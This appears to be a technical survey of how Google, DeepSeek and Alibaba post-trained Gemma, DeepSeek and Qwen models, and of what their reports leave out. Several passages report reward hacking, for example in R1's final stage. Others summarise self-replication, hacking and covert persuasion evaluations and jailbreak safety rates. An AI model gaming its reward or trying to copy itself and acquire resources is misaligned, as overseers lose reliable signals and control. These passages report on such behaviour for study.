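Google post-trained Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) with SFT, then RLHF, then model averaging. The SFT prompts were all English text, some written by people and some synthetic. A larger teacher model, which Google doesn't name, wrote most of the responses. Google names one source of prompts, LMSYS-chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. It used the prompts but not the chatbots' answers. The rest of the data came from internal and public sources, and Google doesn't give the size of any part.

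The SFT stage also included on-policy distillation, which corrects the student model's own mistakes. Meta later used the same method for Muse Glimmer. Google doesn't say how it divided the training between on-policy distillation and ordinary SFT.

For RLHF, Google reused the SFT prompts and trained a new reward model on English preference data, with more emphasis on multi-turn conversations. This reward model was an order of magnitude larger than the model whose outputs it scored. Taken literally, that means around 270 billion parameters for the 27B model, though Google doesn't say whether all three sizes used the same reward model. Meta, by contrast, started its Llama 3 reward model from the weights of the base model.

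The description of the averaging step is ambiguous. Google first writes that it averaged the models obtained after each phase, which sounds like averaging the SFT model with the RLHF model. A few paragraphs later, it writes that it averaged models from several runs of the pipeline with different settings. It may have done both, but anyone reproducing the method would have to guess which models to average.

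Google also doesn't report how much any post-training step improved the models. It did measure the effect of distillation in pre-training, which raised a 2B model's average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7.

### Gemma 3: three methods by citation

In *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google credits a "novel post-training recipe" with large gains in mathematics, chat, instruction following and languages other than English, but describes it in only two short paragraphs. The 27B model scored 89.0 on the MATH benchmark, up from 55.6 for Gemma 2 at the same size. Pre-training had also changed, so the recipe can't account for all of the gain.

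The first paragraph names an improved form of distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher, and reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP. The second lists three sources of reward:

- averaged reward models trained on human feedback
- the results of running code
- known correct answers to mathematics problems

In Google's developer guide, *Introducing Gemma 3*, Sanseviero and Schmid (2025) write that the distillation went directly into the pre-trained checkpoints, so it must have come first. They list reinforcement learning for human preferences, mathematics and code as separate components, but do not say whether Google ran them together or one after another.

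The teacher's identity matters more in post-training than in pre-training. An instruction-tuned teacher has already been through post-training, so its probabilities reflect its tone and refusals as well as its knowledge. Gemma 3 therefore depends partly on how its teacher was trained, but Google publishes neither the teacher's recipe nor its name. The teacher's size could also matter, since in a pre-training experiment in the same report, a small teacher was better for short runs and a large one for long runs. Google does not give the teacher's size or the run length for post-training.

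**BOND** stands for best-of-N distillation. Best-of-N sampling generates $N$ responses whenever a user asks something and keeps the one with the highest reward, which makes every answer $N$ times as expensive. BOND trains the model so that a single response comes from roughly the distribution that the winners would have. If no response is likely to turn up twice, that distribution is

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y \mid x) \approx N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(y)^{N-1}$$

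where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $p(y)$ is the share of its responses that score no higher than $y$. With $N = 4$, a response that beats 90% of the others becomes 2.9 times as likely, and a median one half as likely. Only the ranking counts, not the size of the rewards, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward hacking harder.

**WARM** (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) builds a reward model by averaging the weights of several reward models. These start from the same pre-trained model and train on the same preference data, but with the examples in a different order and slightly different settings. Each run memorises different mislabelled examples, so averaging weakens those errors and keeps what the runs have in common. In the paper's summarization tests, judged by a larger language model, a model trained with WARM beat one trained with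 a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The experiments don't show how much WARM helps with general chat.

**WARP** (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages model weights at three points. During reinforcement learning, the drift penalty applies to the distance from a running average of the model's weights instead of from the SFT model, so the constraint gradually loosens. WARP then merges several models from separate runs, and finally moves the merged model part of the way back towards its starting point to recover abilities it may have lost. The result can serve as the starting point for another round.

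### What a reader of all three papers still cannot know

The three methods could fit together, with WARM supplying the reward, BOND training each model and WARP merging the models. But in the WARP paper, each training run uses a variant of REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and Google doesn't confirm that it replaced this with BOND for Gemma 3.

The word "improved" may cover large changes, as the case of mathematics shows. J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, draws one response from the model in training and two from an "anchor", a running average of the model's weights. It trains the model to reproduce the better of the anchor's two responses, and penalises the model's own response only if it scores lower than both. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the anchor solves a problem one time in ten. Both of its responses will be wrong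 81% of the time. In those cases J-BOND as published would train the model on a wrong answer, and would treat the model's own response the same whether it was right or wrong. This would be a poor way to learn from hard problems. Google presumably changed the algorithm, drew more samples or used another method for mathematics, but it doesn't say which.

Google also gives none of the settings it used for these methods in Gemma 3. In their experiments on the first Gemma models, Sessa and colleagues used batches of 128, a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and several speeds for the anchor. Ramé and colleagues tried WARM with two to ten reward models and found that using more of them delayed reward hacking. Anyone using WARP has to choose the number of rounds, the number of runs in each round, the length of each run and two averaging rates. Five runs in each of three rounds would mean 15 reinforcement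 learning runs, so outsiders can't estimate the compute used without these figures.

The Gemma 3 report omits the number of post-training examples, the sources of the prompts and the weight of each reward. It gives a step count only for the compressed copies of the models, which Google fine-tuned for about 5,000 steps to limit the loss of quality. Google discloses more about pre-training, reporting that it trained the 27B model on 14 trillion tokens using 6,144 chips.

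### A filter paragraph that hardly changes

Google is most consistent about how it filtered the post-training data, which it describes in nearly the same passage in all four reports. It removed duplicates and examples with certain personal information, unsafe or toxic model outputs, or "mistaken self-identification data". The last category presumably means answers in which a model gives the wrong name or maker, a likely problem when other models write much of the data. In the first two reports, Google applied these filters to synthetic data, but from Gemma 3 on it no longer mentions that limit.

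Google also included examples that encourage the model to attribute claims to the text it has been given, to hedge, and to refuse when it would otherwise make something up. It reports that these examples improved factuality scores without lowering others, but it gives no figures and does not explain how the examples were chosen or written. Meta gave more detail for Llama 3, describing how it found questions the model consistently got wrong and trained the model to decline them.

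### Safety policies and tests

For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google lists six kinds of content that the models should not produce:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- personal information that could lead to harm
- hate speech and harassment
- dangerous or malicious content
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

Google filtered the pre-training data and used both SFT and RLHF to steer the models away from such content. The sentence about SFT and RLHF is identical in the two reports, although Google doesn't mention SFT in its description of the Gemma 3 recipe. Google may count distillation as SFT, or it may have copied the sentence from the earlier report. It doesn't say how much safety data it used or how it balanced refusals against helpfulness.

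The Gemma 2 report says much more about testing than about safety training. The 27B model solved 34 of 76 hacking challenges in an easier set and one of 13 in a harder internal set. The proprietary Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 in the easier set. In tests of whether a model could copy itself to other machines and acquire resources, Gemma 2 27B completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps but none of the ten tasks. Google also tested persuasion by secretly instructing Gemma 2 to get paid volunteers to click a suspicious link. It succeeded with 34% of them, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

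Google cut this programme back for Gemma 3, reasoning that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about a less capable one. The launch post, *Introducing Gemma 3*, describes this as matching the intensity of testing to the model's capability. The argument is reasonable for dangerous abilities, which a weaker model is unlikely to have if a stronger one lacks them, but not for refusals, which depend on each model's own safety training. Google did test refusals directly, with a large set of adversarial prompts and human raters, but it calls the violation rate "significantly low" without giving the figure. It also describes a test that used multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, from which it concluded that the models had little knowledge of them.

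### Gemma 4: a thinking mode without a recipe

Google released the Gemma 4 weights on 2 April 2026 and the technical report three months later, according to Kili Technology. Google DeepMind's model card lists an Apache 2.0 licence and both pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions, so outsiders can try their own post-training from the same base. The report discloses less about Google's own post-training than earlier Gemma reports did. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says it will outline the post-training recipe, then calls it "similar" to Gemma 3's with an added thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The filter passage and some notes on formatting follow.

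| | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | "A larger model" | A large instruction-tuned model | Not mentioned |
| Named prompt source | LMSYS-chat-1M | None | None |
| Reinforcement learning | Similar to Gemma 1.1 | Improved BOND, WARM and WARP | Not mentioned |
| Rewards | Reward model about ten times the model's size | Averaged reward models, code execution, known answers | Not mentioned |
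| Data filters | Four types | Same four | Same four |

Google's largest omission is how it trained the thinking mode. It could have used worked solutions from a larger model, reinforcement learning with checked answers, or both. The phrase "similar to Gemma 3" doesn't help much, because Gemma 3 had no thinking mode. The thinking mode probably accounts for much of the 31B model's improvement over Gemma 3 27B, from 20.8 to 89.2 on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 110 to 2150 in Codeforces programming contest ratings.

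The Gemma 4 report also gives less detail about safety. Its list of policies no longer includes medical advice or the disclosure of personal information, though Google says it removed some personal data from the training set. The report no longer names SFT and RLHF as safety methods and refers only to "train-time mitigations". It reports major improvements over Gemma 3 in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals, but again gives no rates. Google says Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as its Gemini models, but the report contains no results on dangerous capabilities, not even from the multiple-choice hazard questions that Google still used for Gemma 3.

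## DeepSeek: V3, R1 and the details added after peer review

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives many of the figures that Google leaves out, but it published much of this information for R1, its best-known model, only after peer review. It released DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, in January 2025. Each model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

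### DeepSeek-V3: a chat model that learned from a reasoning model

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two stages of post-training, SFT and then reinforcement learning. The SFT set had 1.5 million examples. DeepSeek doesn't break down the total by subject, but it does explain where the responses came from. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the responses and human annotators checked them. For mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles, DeepSeek used "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model", presumably an early version of the R1 it released a month later.

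The internal model's answers were accurate but long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking. DeepSeek wanted the accuracy without the rest, so for each field it went through these steps:

1. It paired each problem with its original response and, separately, with a response from R1. The R1 version also had a system prompt that asked for reflection and verification.
2. It trained an expert model for the field on both kinds of example.
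3. It continued with reinforcement learning. After hundreds of steps, the expert had picked up R1's habits and showed them even without the system prompt.
4. It sampled responses from the expert and used rejection sampling to pick the ones for V3's SFT set.

DeepSeek tested this kind of data on V2.5, not on V3 itself. It trained one copy of V2.5 on short reasoning and another on responses from the experts. The second copy scored 83.2 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, against 74.6 for the first, but its mean response was about twice as long (1,510 tokens instead of 769). On LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, it scored 37.4 against 31.1, and its mean response was less than a tenth longer (783 tokens instead of 718). DeepSeek says it chose settings for V3 that balance accuracy against length, but it doesn't give them, and readers can't tell how much the data changed V3's accuracy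 or response length.

During reinforcement learning, V3's responses were scored by rules when a program could check them and by a reward model otherwise. If a free-form question had a reference answer, the reward model judged whether the response matched it. For tasks without one, such as creative writing, it judged the response itself. DeepSeek trained the reward model from V3's SFT checkpoints on preference data that included the reasoning behind each score, which DeepSeek says helps reduce reward hacking.

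DeepSeek also had V3 judge open-ended answers by voting over several verdicts. On RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, V3 scored 89.6 with six votes and 87.0 with one. DeepSeek calls this a constitutional AI approach, after a method in which a model judges responses against written principles. It doesn't list any principles or explain how the votes relate to the reward model's scores. It also gives the GRPO formula but not the group size, learning rate or number of steps.

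Post-training took 5,000 of the 2,788,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek reports for V3, or 0.18%. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $10,000 out of about $5.6 million. The total excludes earlier research and experiments, and the 5,000 hours probably exclude training the internal R1 model, since DeepSeek puts R1-Zero alone at about 101,000 hours. A developer without a reasoning model to learn from would have to spend far more to get the same data.

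The V3 report has no section on safety, and its chapter on post-training describes no safety data.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without examples

R1-Zero started from V3's base model and, as mentioned earlier, went straight to reinforcement learning. A short template told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

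$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

For a mathematics problem, $r_{\text{accuracy}}$ is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For code, it depends on test cases. The term $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards the model for using the tags. GRPO only compares responses to the same question, so once every response in a group has the tags, the format reward cancels out and only accuracy affects training.

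DeepSeek kept neural reward models away from reasoning tasks because of reward hacking and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. Relying on rules instead limited the data. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

For R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* gives most of the settings that are missing for V3.

| Setting | Value |
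|---|---|
| Questions per step | 32 |
| Responses per question | 16 |
| Steps | 10,400 |
| Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Weight of the drift penalty ($\beta$) | 0.001 |
| Longest response | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 from about step 8,200 |
| New reference model | every 400 steps |

Each step used 512 responses, so the whole run used about 5.3 million. The model generated 8,192 at a time, and DeepSeek split these into 16 batches, one per update. By the last of these updates, the responses came from a version of the model that was 15 updates old. The probability ratio in GRPO is meant to correct for this gap. The reference model also kept changing during the run, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted, but not how far it could end up from V3's base.

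During the run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. DeepSeek attributes the growing length of the responses to the model's own adaptation. This is fair for most of the run, since the reward has no term for length. But both the score and the length jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length, which it says caused the jump.

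DeepSeek also describes what failed. Models with 7 and 16 billion parameters repeated themselves as their responses grew longer and made no meaningful progress on AIME, so it moved to models with 32 billion or more. Reward models that score each step of the reasoning were open to reward hacking and brought too little benefit for the computation they required. A tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo was hampered by the huge number of possible continuations of a text. Reports of this kind seldom include such failures, though knowing about them can save other developers a good deal of money.

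The settings allow a rough check on the data. DeepSeek says that the 10,400 steps made up 1.6 epochs, or passes through the questions. This implies a set of

$$\frac{32 \times 10{,}400}{1.6} = 208{,}000 \text{ questions.}$$

DeepSeek's own list of reinforcement learning data, in Supplementary B.3, is much shorter. It has 26,000 questions in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and either 17,000 or 25,000 in programming, because the table and the text differ on whether the 17,000 includes 8,000 bug-fixing tasks. The total is therefore 80,000 or 88,000, which would make the run about four epochs long. Even with all the general prompts, which DeepSeek says it added for R1, the total is at most 166,000.

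These figures can't all describe the same run. DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero and listed only a later selection, or the reported number of epochs may be wrong. Anyone repeating the run needs to know which, because a model that sees each question four times is more likely to memorise the answers.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly on general writing. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix these problems and published scores for the checkpoint after each stage. The table shows three of the benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges responses to general requests.

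| Checkpoint | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | SFT on cold-start data | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all tasks | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

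For the cold start, DeepSeek gathered thousands of reasoning prompts, had R1-Zero answer each one several times, and kept the responses that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then used their examples to rewrite more of it, and people checked the results. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning to use "I" because users find that more engaging. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, so the "I" in R1's reasoning is a product decision and not evidence of how the model works. DeepSeek acknowledges this and warns that the style may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

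The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks then recovered most of those points. DeepSeek used nearly the same settings as for R1-Zero, but added a language reward to each response's total reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the loss because the reward made responses more readable.

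In the GRPO formula, $\varepsilon$ limits how far a batch can usefully change the probability of a response. Developers often set it to about 0.2, but DeepSeek set it to 10, which puts the limits on the ratio of new to old probability at −9 and 11. The ratio is never negative, so the lower limit has no effect, and the upper one matters only for text that has become 11 times as likely. DeepSeek explains that a lower value can cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while a higher one may make training unstable. A reader who assumed the usual value would run quite a different algorithm. DeepSeek doesn't give $\varepsilon$ for R1-Zero, nor the number of steps for this stage of R1.

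DeepSeek then used the new checkpoint to write training data. It sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept the correct ones, about 600,000. When no rule could check an answer, V3 compared it with the reference answer, and DeepSeek gives an example of the judging prompt. It also filtered out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 200,000 more examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, and some of these come from V3's SFT set.

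The exact total is 804,745 examples, of which 49% are mathematics, 26% code, 22% general tasks and under 3% science and logic. They average 5,355 tokens, over six times as many as Llama 3's SFT examples, and add up to about 4.3 billion tokens.

DeepSeek used this set to train V3's base model rather than the checkpoint that had just been through reinforcement learning, so that earlier stage influenced the finished R1 only through the text it helped to produce. The set also worked on other developers' models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B reached 72.6% on AIME after SFT on the 800,000 examples, compared with 47.0% for a copy that DeepSeek instead put through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A developer with a model of that size would gain more from the dataset than from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

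The last stage combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with two reward models for general tasks. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. It used V3 to score each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in length, so that the reward model would not learn to give answers higher scores just for being long. The prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data.

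DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". This model scores the whole response, including the reasoning, whereas the helpfulness model scores only the final summary. DeepSeek doesn't say who assigned the labels, and it doesn't publish the labeling guidelines.

DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. It shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. If each step still had 32 questions, those 400 steps would use at most 12,800 of the 78,000 general prompts that DeepSeek lists.

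Even so, AlpacaEval rose by more than 25 points in this stage, and Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of this increase may come from R1 learning what the judge prefers, because V3 had used Arena-Hard's judging format to rank the preference pairs. But people liked R1 too. In January 2025 it shared first place on Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena) in a ranking that corrects for style. DeepSeek calls the last stage's gains in coding and mathematics marginal, even though R1 gained 283 points on Codeforces.

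### What changed with peer review

Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025 along with the reviewers' reports. CGTN (2025) reported that the journal described R1 as the first major language model to go through formal peer review. Reviewer Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face called this "a very welcome precedent" and said that the risks of such systems are very hard to evaluate if developers don't share much of the process. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*).

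In January 2026, DeepSeek replaced the original preprint with an expanded version. Its appendices are still labeled "Supplementary", and one sentence refers to data that DeepSeek uploaded during the review. Most of the new material was therefore probably part of the submission to Nature, and the 2026 version seems to have collected it in one document without adding much. The main difference is between the original preprint and the later versions.

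| Subject | Preprint of January 2025 | Nature paper and expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stages and rough SFT totals | Prompts by subject, exact SFT breakdown, filters, some judging prompts |
| Settings | Few | Learning rates and batch sizes, steps for some stages |
| Cost | None | 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 |
| Safety tests | None | Public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own test set, 50 languages, jailbreaks |
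| OpenAI outputs | None | A statement on web data and a control experiment |

The Nature version also describes the model in less human terms, according to *DeepSeek responds for the first time to the questioning of OpenAI* (2025). However, the expanded version still has a table on R1-Zero's "aha moment".

The widely reported $294,000 covers only part of the work on R1. It consists of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for the SFT data. It excludes V3's base model and DeepSeek's first experiments, which used a model with about 30 billion parameters. With the base model's hours included, post-training makes up about 5% of the total, compared with 0.18% for V3. R1's post-training took nearly 30 times as many hours as V3's.

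In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek now writes that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add any such text in the final phase of pre-training.

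DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in a model that was not trained on another reasoning model's output. It doesn't show how much the OpenAI text in R1's base model contributed to R1's performance, since that model is far larger and reached a far higher score. DeepSeek's statement also covers only pre-training. R1 reused part of V3's SFT data, in which V2.5 had written the general responses, so a complete answer would have to include V2.5's training data.

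*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* criticizes the reviewed paper for possible contamination of the training data, limited safety evaluations and the peer review itself. Training data is contaminated if it includes test questions or close copies of them. DeepSeek says it removed texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, about six million of them in mathematics alone, but concedes that this filter can't catch paraphrases. It also says it took its mathematics prompts for post-training from competitions before 2023. R1's score of 75% on the 2025 AIME is stronger evidence against contamination, because those questions are newer than the model.

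### Safety with and without the filter

DeepSeek reports safety results with and without the filter on its online service, which makes its tests more useful than most to people who download the weights. The filter first looks for certain keywords in the user's message. If it finds one, V3 reviews the conversation against 11 safety standards, and the service may retract the answer. DeepSeek publishes the review prompt but not the list of keywords.

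DeepSeek wrote 20 questions for each of 28 kinds of risk, in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. It then combined questions from this set with jailbreak instructions from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of human raters on over 95% of a sample. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Model | Direct questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
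| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |

DeepSeek concludes that R1's inherent safety is moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. The results on direct questions support this, but the jailbreak results do not. V3 without its filter is a fairer comparison, because GPT-4o's results may include the effect of OpenAI's filters. In that comparison, R1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as V3. This may be partly because the safety reward applied in at most the last 400 steps of training. On HarmBench, a public benchmark, R1 scored 35.0 without the filter and 89.3 with it. DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on this benchmark to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics.

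The filter doesn't come with the weights. DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to set up a similar one, and warns that further fine-tuning could undo the model's safety training.

### What DeepSeek still withholds

The expanded paper announces the release of the SFT and reinforcement learning data "to the public at xxx", with a placeholder where the link should be. The reviewers received the data as an attachment and could examine it, but the public has only the totals and a few examples. The lack of public access matters most for the 800,000 SFT examples, because they worked so well on other models.

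DeepSeek released code for running R1 but not for training it. It describes the training system in prose, including how the system divides the work of generating responses, scoring them and updating the model, but details that the formulas don't specify remain unknown. It also published the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and six smaller models trained on R1's data, but not those of the three intermediate checkpoints or the two reward models. A later section covers the results of outsiders' attempts to repeat the work from these materials.

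### V3.2 and V4: specialists and more than ten teachers

DeepSeek post-trained its later models differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers preview versions of V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion. Their post-training largely follows that of the previous model, V3.2. For both V3.2 and V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models in separate fields. V3.2 then went through reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, a stage that DeepSeek replaced entirely with on-policy distillation for V4.

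Each V4 specialist starts from the base model and goes through SFT on data from one field, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following. Reinforcement learning with GRPO comes next. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for the model's three levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties on length. More than ten of these models then act as teachers for a single student. The distillation reduces the loss

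$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher number $i$ out of $N$, $w_i$ is that teacher's weight and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

DeepSeek computes this distance over every token in the vocabulary. Estimating it from only the token the student sampled takes less computation, but DeepSeek reports that the noise in such estimates often makes training unstable. Suppose there are two possible tokens. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true distance is 0.51, but the estimate is −0.59 if the student samples the first token and 1.61 if it samples the second. These estimates average out to the right value, but each is far off.

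Each training example probably has a single teacher, although the formula, taken literally, trains the student to match all the teachers on every prompt. DeepSeek writes that the student learns from whichever specialist suits the task, and it mentions sorting the training examples by teacher in a passage on memory use. It doesn't explain how it assigns teachers to examples, and it gives neither the formula's weights nor a full list of the teachers.

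For tasks that no rule can check, DeepSeek has also dropped reward models that return a single score. Instead, the model being trained judges responses using written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores with minimal human annotation, but it reports no comparison with the older method and publishes none of the criteria. It also doesn't say whether it still limits such rewards to the end of training, which matters because of the reward hacking in R1.

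DeepSeek discloses much more about its engineering. It explains, for example, why it saves unfinished responses when a machine fails. Short responses are more likely to be complete before an interruption, so restarting the unfinished ones from scratch would gradually teach the model to write less. DeepSeek gives token counts, batch sizes and learning rates for pre-training, but no dataset sizes or step counts for post-training. It says only that the GRPO settings stayed close to those in its earlier work.

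The V4 report has no section on safety, and its post-training chapter mentions neither safety data nor a safety reward. DeepSeek calls the release a preview, so it may still publish more. But so far it has not made it standard practice to disclose as much detail as it did after the peer review of R1.

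## Alibaba: from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models that DeepSeek used in several of its R1 experiments. Its Qwen Team wrote full technical reports on Qwen2.5 in December 2024 and on Qwen3 in 2025. The Qwen2.5 report discloses more about datasets and settings, and the Qwen3 report more about what each stage achieved. For Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, Alibaba published a blog post and model cards.

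### Qwen2.5: a million examples, then two kinds of reinforcement learning

Alibaba released base and post-trained weights for seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Five sizes have an Apache 2.0 licence, and the 3B and 72B models have Alibaba's own licences. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), post-training consisted of SFT, followed by "offline" and then "online" reinforcement learning.

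The SFT set probably had over a million examples, the figure the report gives with the training settings. Elsewhere, the report mentions "millions" of SFT examples, and in another place it gives one million as the total for all three stages. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives over 500,000 SFT examples for the previous generation, about half as many. Both generations were trained with two passes through the data, sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, and a learning rate that fell from $7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $7 \times 10^{-7}$.

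Alibaba describes the SFT data for eight areas, and in most of them a program or another model checked the examples:

- For long answers, it took long texts from the pre-training data and generated questions that each text would answer. Qwen2 then filtered out poor matches.
- For instruction following, language models wrote each instruction together with code that tests whether a response obeys it. Only responses that passed went into the set.
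- For programming, it built examples in nearly 40 languages, partly from question-and-answer websites and GitHub, and ran unit tests on the code.
- For mathematics, it used rejection sampling, guided by a reward model and known answers.
- For less common languages, it translated instructions, generated responses and compared their meaning with the originals.

The other three areas are structured data such as tables, logic, and varied system prompts. A critic model and several scoring agents then evaluated the responses, and Alibaba kept only those that every scorer rated flawless. The report gives a size for only one area, 70,000 new questions in logic, so readers can't compare the overall mix with Meta's for Llama 3.

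Alibaba uses DPO for the stage it calls offline reinforcement learning. The SFT model answered new questions in mathematics, coding, instruction following and logic, and the responses went through the same kinds of checks as before. Responses that passed were paired as chosen with rejected ones that failed, with some further review by people and programs. The pairs therefore mostly record whether a response was right, whereas Meta's preference data for Llama 3 mostly recorded which of two conversational answers people preferred. Alibaba produced about 150,000 pairs and trained on these for one epoch at a learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-7}$. The report does not give DPO's $\beta$.

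The DPO stage also used the Online Merging Optimizer, which Alibaba had already used for Qwen2 to limit the loss of other abilities when a model learns human preferences.

### Six criteria for one reward model

The online stage used GRPO with a reward model. People and automated systems labeled the preference pairs for this model by six criteria:

- truthfulness
- helpfulness
- conciseness
- relevance
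- harmlessness
- debiasing, meaning freedom from bias about gender, race, nationality, politics and so on

Each criterion comes with a short definition. A harmless response, for example, avoids content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour. These definitions are more than Meta published of its annotation guidelines, but they don't explain how a labeler should handle the difficult cases, where two criteria conflict. For instance, a truthful, concise and relevant answer to a dangerous question could still be harmful.

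The questions came from public datasets and Alibaba's own harder set. Qwen checkpoints at various stages of training generated the responses. Alibaba also added the DPO pairs. It then used the same questions for reinforcement learning, with eight responses to each question. Each batch had 2,048 responses, covering 256 questions, and each episode also had 2,048 responses. If an episode was one round of generating responses, as it probably was, the model was updated once per round and always learned from its own current output. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, by contrast, used each round of responses for 16 updates.

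Alibaba gave priority to questions whose responses varied most in score. The GRPO formula suggests a good reason. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so two responses to a question that score 0.50 and 0.52 get advantages of −1 and +1, as if they had scored 0 and 1. A gap of 0.02 may be only noise in the reward model, so the update could push the model in an arbitrary direction. Larger gaps are more likely to reflect real differences in quality.

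The report also compares the 72-billion-parameter reward model with three others on four benchmarks. The model came first on two, second on one and third on one. Alibaba found that a better benchmark score for a reward model does not necessarily lead to a better chat model after reinforcement learning, but the report shows no data for this. The reward model is not among the releases listed in the report, and if the finding is right, outsiders couldn't rely on benchmarks to choose a replacement.

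The Qwen2.5 report covers safety only briefly. Alibaba had listed safety among the skills in Qwen2's SFT data, but none of the eight areas for Qwen2.5 is about safety. That leaves harmlessness and debiasing, which are criteria for the reward model. The report's safety scores, such as 92.7 on the safety part of RewardBench, are also for the reward model and measure how well it picks the better of two responses. The report gives no violation or refusal rates for the released chat models.

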